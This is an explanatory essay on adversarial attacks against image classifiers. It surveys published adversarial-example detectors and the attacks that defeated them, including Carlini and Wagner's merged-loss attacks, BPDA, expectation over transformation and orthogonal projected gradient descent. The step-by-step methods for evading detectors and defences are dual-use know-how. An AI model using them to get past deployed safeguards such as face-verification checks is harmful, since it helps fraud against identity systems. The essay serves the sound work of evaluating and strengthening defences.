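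Evasion in a broader sense is common. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get forged driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these methods resembles a change of 8/255 per pixel. The sceptics are right that the small-perturbation threat model describes few known attackers, but the 2018 survey was also right that people fool deployed classifiers.

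Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case, even if no such attacker exists. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. A detector that catches cropped and blurred phishing pages may be worth installing even if an expert with full access could defeat it, as long as its makers don't claim that it does more.

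## Detectors, and what happened to ten of them when the attacker knew about them

A detector gives a classifier one more possible answer. With a detection score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the combined system is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To beat this combination, an attacker needs an image within the perturbation budget that gets a wrong label and scores no higher than $\tau$. Every such image would have fooled the classifier on its own, so adding a detector to an unchanged classifier can only narrow the attacker's options. How much depends on the score, which a defender can build using the classifier, its training data and adversarial examples, as *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes.

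Rejecting an input makes sense only if the system has a fallback. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a face recognition system could call in a person and a semi-autonomous machine could hand back control.

Input cleaning is a separate defence in which a cleaner, which Akhtar and Mian call a rectifier, changes the attacked image so that the classifier gives it the same label as the original. Cleaning always ends with a label, whereas a detector can work without determining the right one.

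Out-of-distribution detection is closer to adversarial detection. It looks for inputs unlike the training data, whatever the reason, and some of its methods carry over. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reused a score from their work on unfamiliar inputs, which tend to get lower confidence than ordinary ones. The score caught adversarial images when the attack stopped at about 50% confidence. They then made adversarial images with typical confidence patterns, and these got past it. This raised the average $L_2$ change from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82, and the search for such images did not always succeed. Conversely, the adversarial detector in *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a particle physics paper, flagged some real collision data that nobody had attacked.

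### Looking for a mark that natural images lack

Researchers turned to detection in 2016 and 2017 because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing. Recognising an attacked image seemed easier, provided that attacked images share some feature that natural ones lack.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples must, by definition, have a different distribution from the training images. If the adversarial examples of a class had the same distribution as its training images, the classifier would label them correctly, because it has learned that distribution, and they would not be adversarial. A good statistical test with enough examples will therefore find the difference.

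The argument has a gap, because an input can fool a classifier without being unnatural. A network that classifies 99% of test digits correctly gets 1% wrong, and those are ordinary, unaltered digits. Even where the two distributions differ, the difference may not be detectable in a single image, and a detector has to judge single images.

Other teams put the assumption in geometric terms. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that an attack pushes the image off this manifold. Because the image may land very near the region of the wrong class, where distance alone will not reveal it, they added another score to cover that case. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*,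 reason that a network is reliable only between examples it has seen and should refuse to answer elsewhere.

The detectors did very well against the attacks in use at the time. Gong, Wang and Ku's *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017) separated adversarial from clean images with over 99% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. It was over 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

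The detectors' designers had also considered attackers who knew about the detectors. Li and Li built one detector with over 99% accuracy but dropped it because an attacker who knew about it could erase the traces it relied on. Metzen and colleagues attacked their own detector using a loss that combined the classifier's and the detector's. At some settings, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. They then retrained the detector against this attack as the attack adapted, and the detector's accuracy recovered to more than 70%.

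Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their main detector too, by adding a penalty that kept the image's score in the normal range. The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of images. They took this as a sign that evasion was hard, though they warned that later attacks might bypass the detector completely. Their result is weak evidence that evasion is hard, because the search may just have been poor.

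### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven papers and tested them against three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector, and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their parameters. This is the white-box case.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

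The order of the tests matters because some results make later tests unnecessary. A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it need not be tested against better-informed attackers, and one that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker will also withstand an attacker who knows less. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for detectors that stop the unaware attacker but fail against the perfect-knowledge one.

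To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner usually split the training data in half. The defender trains on one half, and the attacker trains a substitute model on the other and uses that model to mount a transfer attack.

All three attackers use the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Most of the original papers had used the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels at a time. A detector may make the attacker succeed less often, or as often but only with a larger change, so the results include both the success rate and the mean $L_2$ distance from the original image. Without a detector, that distance was 2.05 on MNIST.

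### Second networks

Three of the ten detectors use a network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues add an "adversarial" class to the classifier. They train an ordinary network, generate adversarial examples against it, assign them all to the new class, and train a fresh network on the clean and adversarial images together. Gong and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate binary classifier on the same kind of mixture. Metzen and colleagues also train a separate network, but its input is the activations in a middle layer of the classifier rather than the pixels.

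Experiments by Grosse and colleagues gave an early hint of trouble. When they trained the extra class on fast gradient sign images, it caught only 9.63% of JSMA images, apparently because it had learned to recognise only the attack it was trained on. Training on JSMA images worked much better, with 96.6% of fast gradient sign images detected at a comparable setting.

Carlini and Wagner trained both pixel-based detectors on images from the same strong attack they would face, to give them the best chance. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, the one that adds an extra class to the classifier caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST, and the network labelled half of the rest correctly. The separate detector caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, where neither detector's designers had claimed success, the false positive rate was too high for practical use even against this attacker.

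Then they attacked the network with the extra class directly. They needed no new method, because the detector is part of the classifier and "adversarial" is just another wrong answer to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, even though the detector had previously caught nearly everything. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26, which means the changes to the input were about 10% larger.

### One function for two networks

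A separate detector takes more work, because the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. Let $Z_F$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and $Z_D$ the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector flags the input. The merged function $G$ keeps those $N$ logits as they are and adds one more score,

$$G(x)_{N+1} = M(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big),$$

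where $M(x)$ is the largest of the $N$ logits.

$G$ behaves like a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 5 and 1. If the detector's output is 0.4, the extra class scores (1 + 0.4) × 5 = 7, which is more than the largest logit, 5, so $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the detector's output is −0.2, the extra class scores (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 4, so $G$ outputs the second class, as the classifier would.

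Suppose the attacker wants the image classified as the first class, whose logit is 2. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest rival score minus the target's score. While the detector's output is 0.4, the extra class is the highest rival and the loss is 7 − 2 = 5, so gradient descent works on evading the detector. Once the output has fallen to −0.2, the second class is the highest rival and the loss is 5 − 2 = 3, so gradient descent works on changing the label. The switch between the two tasks is automatic. If the first class ends up with the highest score, the image is misclassified and the detector doesn't flag it.

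The construction works only if the largest logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not state. With logits of −2, −5 and −1 and a detector output of 0.4, the extra class would score −1.4 and lose to −1, so $G$ would pass an image that the detector flags. An easy fix is to add the same large enough constant to every logit, which makes the largest one positive without changing the label or the softmax output.

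Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others, so a single value of $c$, the constant that weighs the loss against the size of the change, can work for the whole search.

With $G$ in place of the logits, the attack beat the detector by Gong and colleagues on every image, at a mean distance of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, that detector and the one by Grosse and colleagues each added less than 5% to the distance.

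The detector by Metzen and colleagues did little better. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of the simple attacks. When the attacker used the stronger attack without knowing about the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. They found it hard to train, so better training might have improved these results somewhat. The perfect-knowledge attack defeated it completely. This attack increased the mean distance from the original images by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

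### Principal components

Another group of defences uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes images by the directions in which they vary. The first component is the direction of greatest variation across the training images, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation. MNIST has 784 components, one for each pixel, and the last ones describe variation that rarely occurs.

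Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images have unusual coefficients on these last components. Their detector rescales each coefficient by its typical spread in natural images, then measures how much the late coefficients vary within one image. It perfectly separated clean MNIST images from both kinds of adversarial image they tried. Every image made with the fast gradient sign method lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

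Carlini and Wagner traced this suspicious figure to the way MNIST was made. Each digit sits in the middle of a blank frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist largely of those border pixels and together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Dividing by such a small spread gives even the faintest grey speck in the margin an enormous score, so the detector was checking for nonzero pixels near the border.

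An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. More generally, Carlini and Wagner could hide an attack from it by changing only the early components. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, they saw no difference between natural and adversarial images even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured a clear difference on CIFAR-10 for simpler attacks, so the difference depended on the attack method. With the iterative attack, a random adversarial image scored higher than a random clean one about 93% of the time.

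Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, use PCA to discard the late components and train the classifier on the rest, so an attacker can no longer use the discarded ones. Their method does not reject any inputs. They found that a successful attack needed up to five times as much modification, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

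Carlini and Wagner also found a benefit, but a smaller one. They trained 26 simple fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components, and the network with 25 was nearly three times as robust as the one with all 784. However, almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images, was both more robust and more accurate than the 25-component network, even without a defence. Applying the same reduction to a convolutional network added no robustness.

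Li and Li apply PCA inside the network. They collect statistics of each convolutional layer's activations, such as extreme values and percentiles, and a simple classifier on each layer uses them to classify the image. They expected these statistics to stop gradient attacks, because an attacker cannot usefully differentiate them. Carlini and Wagner did not need to test this, because the detector did little better than guessing even against an attacker unaware of it. The first layer's classifier caught 62% of adversarial examples on MNIST, with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 40%.

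Carlini and Wagner also report false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the complete chain of layers, but these figures deserve less weight because they describe a chain that rejects an image if any layer flags it. In Li and Li's design, an image passes as soon as one layer classifies it as normal, so additional layers should lower the false positive rate. The weak first-layer results hold under either rule.

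### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images. It measures the distance between a suspicious batch and a collection of natural images, using a metric called the maximum mean discrepancy. To judge whether this distance is large, the tester pools the images, repeatedly splits them at random into two piles, and measures the distance between the piles each time. If the original distance is larger than almost all the distances between random piles, the batch and the natural images probably come from different sources.

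In their experiments, a batch of 50 adversarial examples was usually enough for detection. But detecting JSMA, which alters few pixels, took 100, and an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even with 500.

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the test found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. That conclusion is rather broad given that it rests on one test, which in practice approximates a more powerful test that would take too much computation to run. Still, a method that needs more than 10,000 attacked images to detect an attack can't be used to block those images.

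Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues proposed, works on single images. It looks at the last hidden layer of the network and measures how crowded the image's surroundings are with training images of the class that the network has just predicted. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for $x$, and $X_t$ the training images of the predicted class $t$, the score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

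A training image in exactly the same place contributes 1 to the sum, one at a distance of $\sigma$ contributes 0.37, and one at $3\sigma$ about 0.0001. The detector rejects an image with a low score because few training images from its supposed class are nearby.

On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of adversarial images had a lower density than the originals, while Carlini and Wagner found that 80% had a higher density, so the detector would have rated those images as more normal than the originals. Both groups used attacks by Carlini and Wagner, but Feinman's team used the $L_0$ version, which makes large changes to a few pixels and produced images at a mean $L_2$ distance of 2.70 from the originals. The $L_2$ version needs less than a tenth of that distance. The two groups also used different networks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, adversarial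 examples need not have low density.

On MNIST, the density score caught attackers who didn't know about it and was hard to evade. Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack's loss that stays positive until the image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then moved it into a denser region. The mean distance from the original images rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people begin to notice something wrong with the digits.

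### Dropout, where the obvious attack failed

The other score from Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. If the defender leaves dropout on after training, the same image gets a slightly different output on each run. The defender hopes that a natural image will keep its label whichever parts are switched off, and that an adversarial image's label will change between runs because it depends on a delicate combination of small effects.

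The detector runs the image through the network many times and adds up the variances of the class probabilities to measure uncertainty. For two classes and two runs, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) give an uncertainty of 0.08. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.86, 0.14) give 0.0008. With the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST, the detector would reject the first image and accept the second.

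This detector was the best of the ten. Against an attacker who didn't know about it, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST's digits and 95% on CIFAR-10's photographs. Most of the others did worse on the photographs than on the digits.

To attack this detector with full knowledge of it, Carlini and Wagner first tried the same approach as before, with the uncertainty score in $G$ in place of the detector's output. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A tester who stopped there could have reported in good faith that the defence withstood an adaptive white-box attack more than half the time.

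The reason was numerical. The uncertainty score uses softmax probabilities instead of logits, so once again no single value of $c$ worked.

They gave up on steering the uncertainty directly and went after its cause. If nearly every random version of the network assigns the target label to an image, the outputs agree and the uncertainty is small. They therefore drew $K$ fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimised the total loss over all of them:

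$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

Each term uses logits, so gradient descent works well again. Changing only the loss raised the success rate to 98%; the attacker had the same knowledge and access in both attempts.

An experiment by Feinman and colleagues had already pointed to this weakness. When they let a simple iterative attack on CIFAR-10 continue well past misclassification, only 4% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals. An image far enough inside the wrong class keeps its wrong label even when parts of the network are switched off.

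But evasion required more distortion, with the distance rising to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, even though their altered photographs still looked normal. They attribute the extra distortion to transferability. An image that has to fool many random versions of a network is much like one that has to fool a network the attacker has never seen, and on CIFAR-10 such images need about four times the usual distortion.

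### Blurring, and what evasion cost

The tenth defence, also by Li and Li, replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it before classification. It cleans the input, although Carlini and Wagner count it among the detectors. Blurring undid 80% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about the defence and changed each image as little as possible. One who instead aimed for high-confidence misclassifications could defeat it, but needed about three times the distortion.

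An attacker who knew about the blur needed no extra distortion. Averaging neighbouring pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and ran the usual attack on the combined network.

The table lists the mean distances for the cases where the perfect-knowledge attack had to change the image measurably more. The last column converts each distance into the change per pixel value, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale, that would result from spreading the change evenly over the image.

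| Detector | Images | Distance without detector | Distance with detector | Steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 19 → 21 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 19 → 21 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 19 → 35 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 19 → 34 |
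| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 0.8 → 1.0 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 → 5 |

The percentages make the defences look more effective on CIFAR-10 than they are. The attacker starts from a change of about one step in 255, so even after a fivefold increase, the change is still very hard to see.

### Does the attacker really know all that?

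Defenders can object to these results on the grounds that nobody will give an attacker the detector's parameters. Metzen and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote. A company often has to show users its classifier's output but can keep the detector's output private, so access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, likewise considers it unlikely that an attacker would learn a classifier's trained parameters. It still includes the perfect-knowledge case because that gives an upper bound on the damage.

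The limited-knowledge experiments answer much of the objection, since that attacker has never seen the detector's parameters. As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network through a substitute and succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.1. Against a network with the extra class, they had the same success rate at a mean distance of 5.3. Keeping the parameters secret does raise the distance an attacker needs, from 2.05 to 5.1, but this happens even without the detector, which added only about 4% to the distance.

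Attacks also evaded the other detectors. Images made to evade one copy of the inner-layer detector also evaded another copy 84% of the time, or 98% if the attacker accepted 28% more distortion. For dropout on MNIST, 90% of the images also evaded a second copy, or 98% with 15% more distortion. The density score was the easiest to evade. An attacker with 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, needed the same amount of distortion as one with full access.

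Similar results predate all ten detectors. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues compared attackers with perfect and limited knowledge. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the attacker with limited knowledge was still highly successful against support vector machines, using substitute data only a fifth the size of the training set. Neural networks resisted some of the attacks better.

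In these tests, even the limited-knowledge attacker knew the type of detector, could train a close copy on similar data, and had full access to the classifier when the detector was a separate model. An attacker without any of this is closer to the zero-knowledge attacker, and several of the ten detectors caught most of that attacker's images. Keeping these details secret can therefore help until an attacker learns them.

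Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence shouldn't depend on its design staying secret, because a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. Carlini and colleagues apply this even to attackers with only black-box access to the model, who may still learn which algorithm the defence uses. Bhagoji and colleagues accept the principle and tested their defence against a fully informed attacker. Rejections can also reveal that a detector exists. In the face recognition example, an attacker who is sent to a human guard learns that something flagged the picture.

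### What ten broken detectors prove

When Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors with full knowledge of them, gradient descent found images that were close to ordinary ones and fooled both the classifier and the detector. All their attacks were targeted, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should need even smaller changes.

The attacks also undermined the detectors' assumption that adversarial examples are inherently different from natural images. Blank borders in the images explained one supposed mark of adversarial examples. Another supposed mark was low density, but a different attack produced examples with high density. The learned detectors could recognise the adversarial images in their training set but not images made to avoid them. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known property inherently sets adversarial examples apart. They do not claim that no such property exists,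 which ten failures could not prove. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their paper conceding that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, but noting that these attacks take more computation.

Carlini and Wagner did not test two of the ten detectors, the batch test and the inner-layer PCA detector, against an attacker who knew about them, because both had already failed against one who did not. Seven of the ten had no public code, even after requests to their designers, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. A poor reconstruction could make a detector look worse than it was, so in several cases they checked theirs by reproducing the original results on simple attacks.

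Carlini and Wagner left two stronger versions untested. Feinman and colleagues had combined density and dropout uncertainty in one detector because each caught images that the other missed, but Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores separately. They also trained the inner-layer detector on a fixed set of adversarial examples, without the adaptive retraining that had brought its accuracy back above 70% in experiments by Metzen and colleagues, though only against a single, fairly simple attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that when a defender changes a defence, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account, so neither success against the old attack nor the old version's failure shows whether the new version works. Later experience gives little reason for optimism, because the designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues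 broke had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising lead. With dropout, even a fully informed attacker had to make images that would fool networks they had not seen, so the difficulty of evasion depended on how well adversarial examples transfer between networks. If someone found a way to stop them transferring, a randomised detector might work.

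## How a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong

When Carlini and Wagner changed the loss function in their attack on the dropout detector, the attack's success rate rose to 98%, though the detector had not changed. A failed attack, like their first attempt, leaves it unclear whether the budget permits no adversarial example or the search missed one.

An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the permitted images. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ permitted images, a number with 3,780 digits. An attack with 100 steps tries 100 of them. Random testing is also likely to miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to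 show that no attack works.

A 100-step search can succeed only because the gradient shows how to change all 3,072 values at once, so gradient masking can easily make the search fail.

### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined how often masked gradients had hidden a defence's weakness. They tested the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. The remaining two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not bring either below its claimed accuracy.

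Masking can arise by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of the defence, and they found three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the network or the input. The gradient from one run describes a network that the next run will not use.
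- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, for example when a defence runs an image through a second network many times. The gradient is roughly a product with one factor per stage. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.

Masking often leaves traces in the results. If every search were perfect, an attacker with more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget could never do worse than one with less. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a search has gone wrong:

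- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

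Buckman and colleagues' own results for thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, showed the second sign. Their best white-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made on a different model, with no access to the defence, cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 67%, and the white-box attack was evidently not working properly.

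A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, and the checks also fail on some defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for masking with attacks that need no gradients, but note that the methods available in 2019 worked poorly against randomised models.

### Replacing a step on the backward pass

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel at 0.62 reaches the network as 0.6, and would still do so at 0.63. Because such a tiny change doesn't affect the loss, the pixel's gradient entry is zero and PGD never moves it. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can still change the network's input by raising the pixel from 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7.

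Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the image through the whole defence, including the rounding, and computes how the loss changes with the *rounded* value. The attacker then applies this gradient to the original pixel, as if the rounding did nothing. If the loss rises with the rounded value, the pixel climbs through 0.63 and 0.64. The network's input stays at 0.6 until the pixel passes 0.65, then jumps to 0.7.

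If $g$ is the awkward step and $L$ the loss of the network behind it, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a preprocessing step $g$ that has no useful derivative. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, as with rounding or JPEG compression, the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as the identity. For other preprocessing steps, the attacker finds a smooth function that resembles $g$ and uses its derivative instead. The attacker still uses the real $g$ on the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth version there as well made the attack much weaker or useless. BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack usually needs more iterations than it would with exact gradients.

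Attacking thermometer encoding requires the more general version of BPDA. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues wanted it to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against Buckman and colleagues' own attack but 0% against BPDA, with the same limit on the perturbation. With adversarial training, BPDA reduced its accuracy from the claimed 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues had used their weaker attack to train the network as well as to test it, so the network had never learned to resist the stronger one.

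### Averaging over randomness

Randomised defences need a different remedy. Suppose a defence transforms each image at random before classification. For half of the transformations, raising a certain pixel increases the loss at a rate of 3, and for the other half it decreases the loss at a rate of 2. Raising the pixel therefore helps the attacker on average, increasing the loss at a rate of 0.5. But $L_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With one random draw per step, it is equally likely to raise or lower the pixel, so on average it makes no progress.

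If the attacker averages the gradient over ten draws, the result is positive 62% of the time and negative only 17%, so the pixel drifts in the right direction. More draws make each step more reliable. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and it rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big],$$

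where $t$ is a randomly chosen transformation. The attacker has to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw. Carlini and Wagner's sum over many copies of the dropout network is a close relative.

Xie and colleagues built a defence that randomly resizes each ImageNet photograph and pads it with a random border. When they attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, it kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence with expectation over transformation (EOT) at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. The original attack had produced images that fooled the classifier only at the few sizes and positions it used.

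A second randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network, usually those with weak activations. Its designers tested it only with a single-step attack. An attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, reduced its accuracy to zero with the same limit on how much the input could change.

Some defences clean each image with a generative model, a long computation that makes the gradients vanish. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, or by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

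One of the seven papers proposed a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances from an input to its neighbours. The designers had attacked it adaptively and failed, which they took as evidence that it was hard to evade. But Athalye and colleagues found that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker needed only examples misclassified by a larger margin, which the designers' search had not found.

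### Mistakes in running the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six reasons why attacks fail, with a way to detect each one automatically and a fix. Two are the shattered and random gradients described above. Another is a programming error. PGD generates a series of images, and the versions in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last image even if it had failed and an earlier one had succeeded. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, this error discarded a working adversarial example for 23% of the images.

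An even simpler way to weaken an attack is to stop it too early. One defence, a group of networks that vote, had 48% robust accuracy in its designers' test, which used ten steps of PGD, but 100 steps reduced that to zero.

Pintor and colleagues also re-examined two detectors, using 100 test images for each. The original attack on the first detector left robust accuracy at 77%. It used gradients so small that the image hardly changed, and it stopped after 50 steps. Rescaling the gradients and doubling the steps reduced robust accuracy to 1%. The second detector, deep neural rejection, adds a class for adversarial inputs, and the original attack sometimes moved images into that class and could not move them out again. Running the attack for longer and steering it away from the extra class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

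A well-regarded automatic attack could have missed the first problem. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left the first detector with 3% robust accuracy under one standard loss but 68% under another. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing. The checks find known faults, but passing them doesn't mean that a stronger attack would fail.

### Two conditions at once

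Even with good gradients and no bugs, attacking a classifier that has a detector is harder than attacking the classifier alone. Against the classifier alone, PGD searches for an image that the classifier mislabels, and a simple projection keeps the image within the perturbation budget. With a detector, the image must also avoid detection, and there is no simple way to project it into the set of images that the detector accepts.

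The usual answer is to add the two goals together. Let $\ell(x')$ be a classifier loss that becomes negative when the image gets the wrong label, and let $d(x')$ be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that it is negative when the detector accepts the image. The attacker then minimises

$$\ell(x') + \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts. The attack succeeds only if both terms are negative, but a low sum does not guarantee that.

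Suppose two images are within the perturbation budget. The first has $\ell = 0.5$ and $d = -3$. The detector does not flag it, but the classifier still labels it correctly, so the attack has failed. The second has $\ell = -0.1$ and $d = -0.2$, so it fools both the classifier and the detector. With $\lambda = 1$ the sums are −2.5 and −0.3, and the optimiser chooses the first image because its sum is lower. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste, because the attack has used its budget to exceed one condition while the other remains unmet.

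A value of 0.1 for $\lambda$ would fix this example, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. It can differ from image to image, and a value that works near the end of a search may be wrong at the start. Carlini and Wagner's merged function largely avoided the waste because it switched automatically between the two goals.

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two alternatives to the weighted sum. The selective method checks the image's label before each step. If the image does not yet have the label the attacker wants, the step follows only the classifier's gradient; otherwise, it follows only the detector's. There is no $\lambda$ to tune, and the relative sizes of the two gradients don't matter.

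The selective method can still undo its own progress, because a step that improves one condition often worsens the other. The orthogonal method deals with this by removing the conflicting part of each step. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the classifier's loss and (−2, 1) for the detector's. The attacker wants to lower both losses. A step against the classifier's gradient, with a step size of 0.1, changes the pixels by (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers the classifier's loss by 1.0 but raises the detector's by 0.5.

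The part of the classifier's gradient, (3, 1), that lies along the detector's gradient, (−2, 1), is (2, −1). Subtracting it leaves (1, 2), which is at right angles to the detector's gradient. A step of 0.1 against this new direction changes the pixels by (−0.1, −0.2). The classifier's loss now falls by only 0.5, but the detector's loss does not change, because the two pixels' effects on it are +0.2 and −0.2. Once the image has the wrong label, the attacker instead subtracts from the detector's gradient the part that lies along the classifier's.

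The cancellation is exact only to first order. The detector's loss still changes slightly, because real loss functions are curved and projecting the image back into the perturbation budget can change the step's direction.

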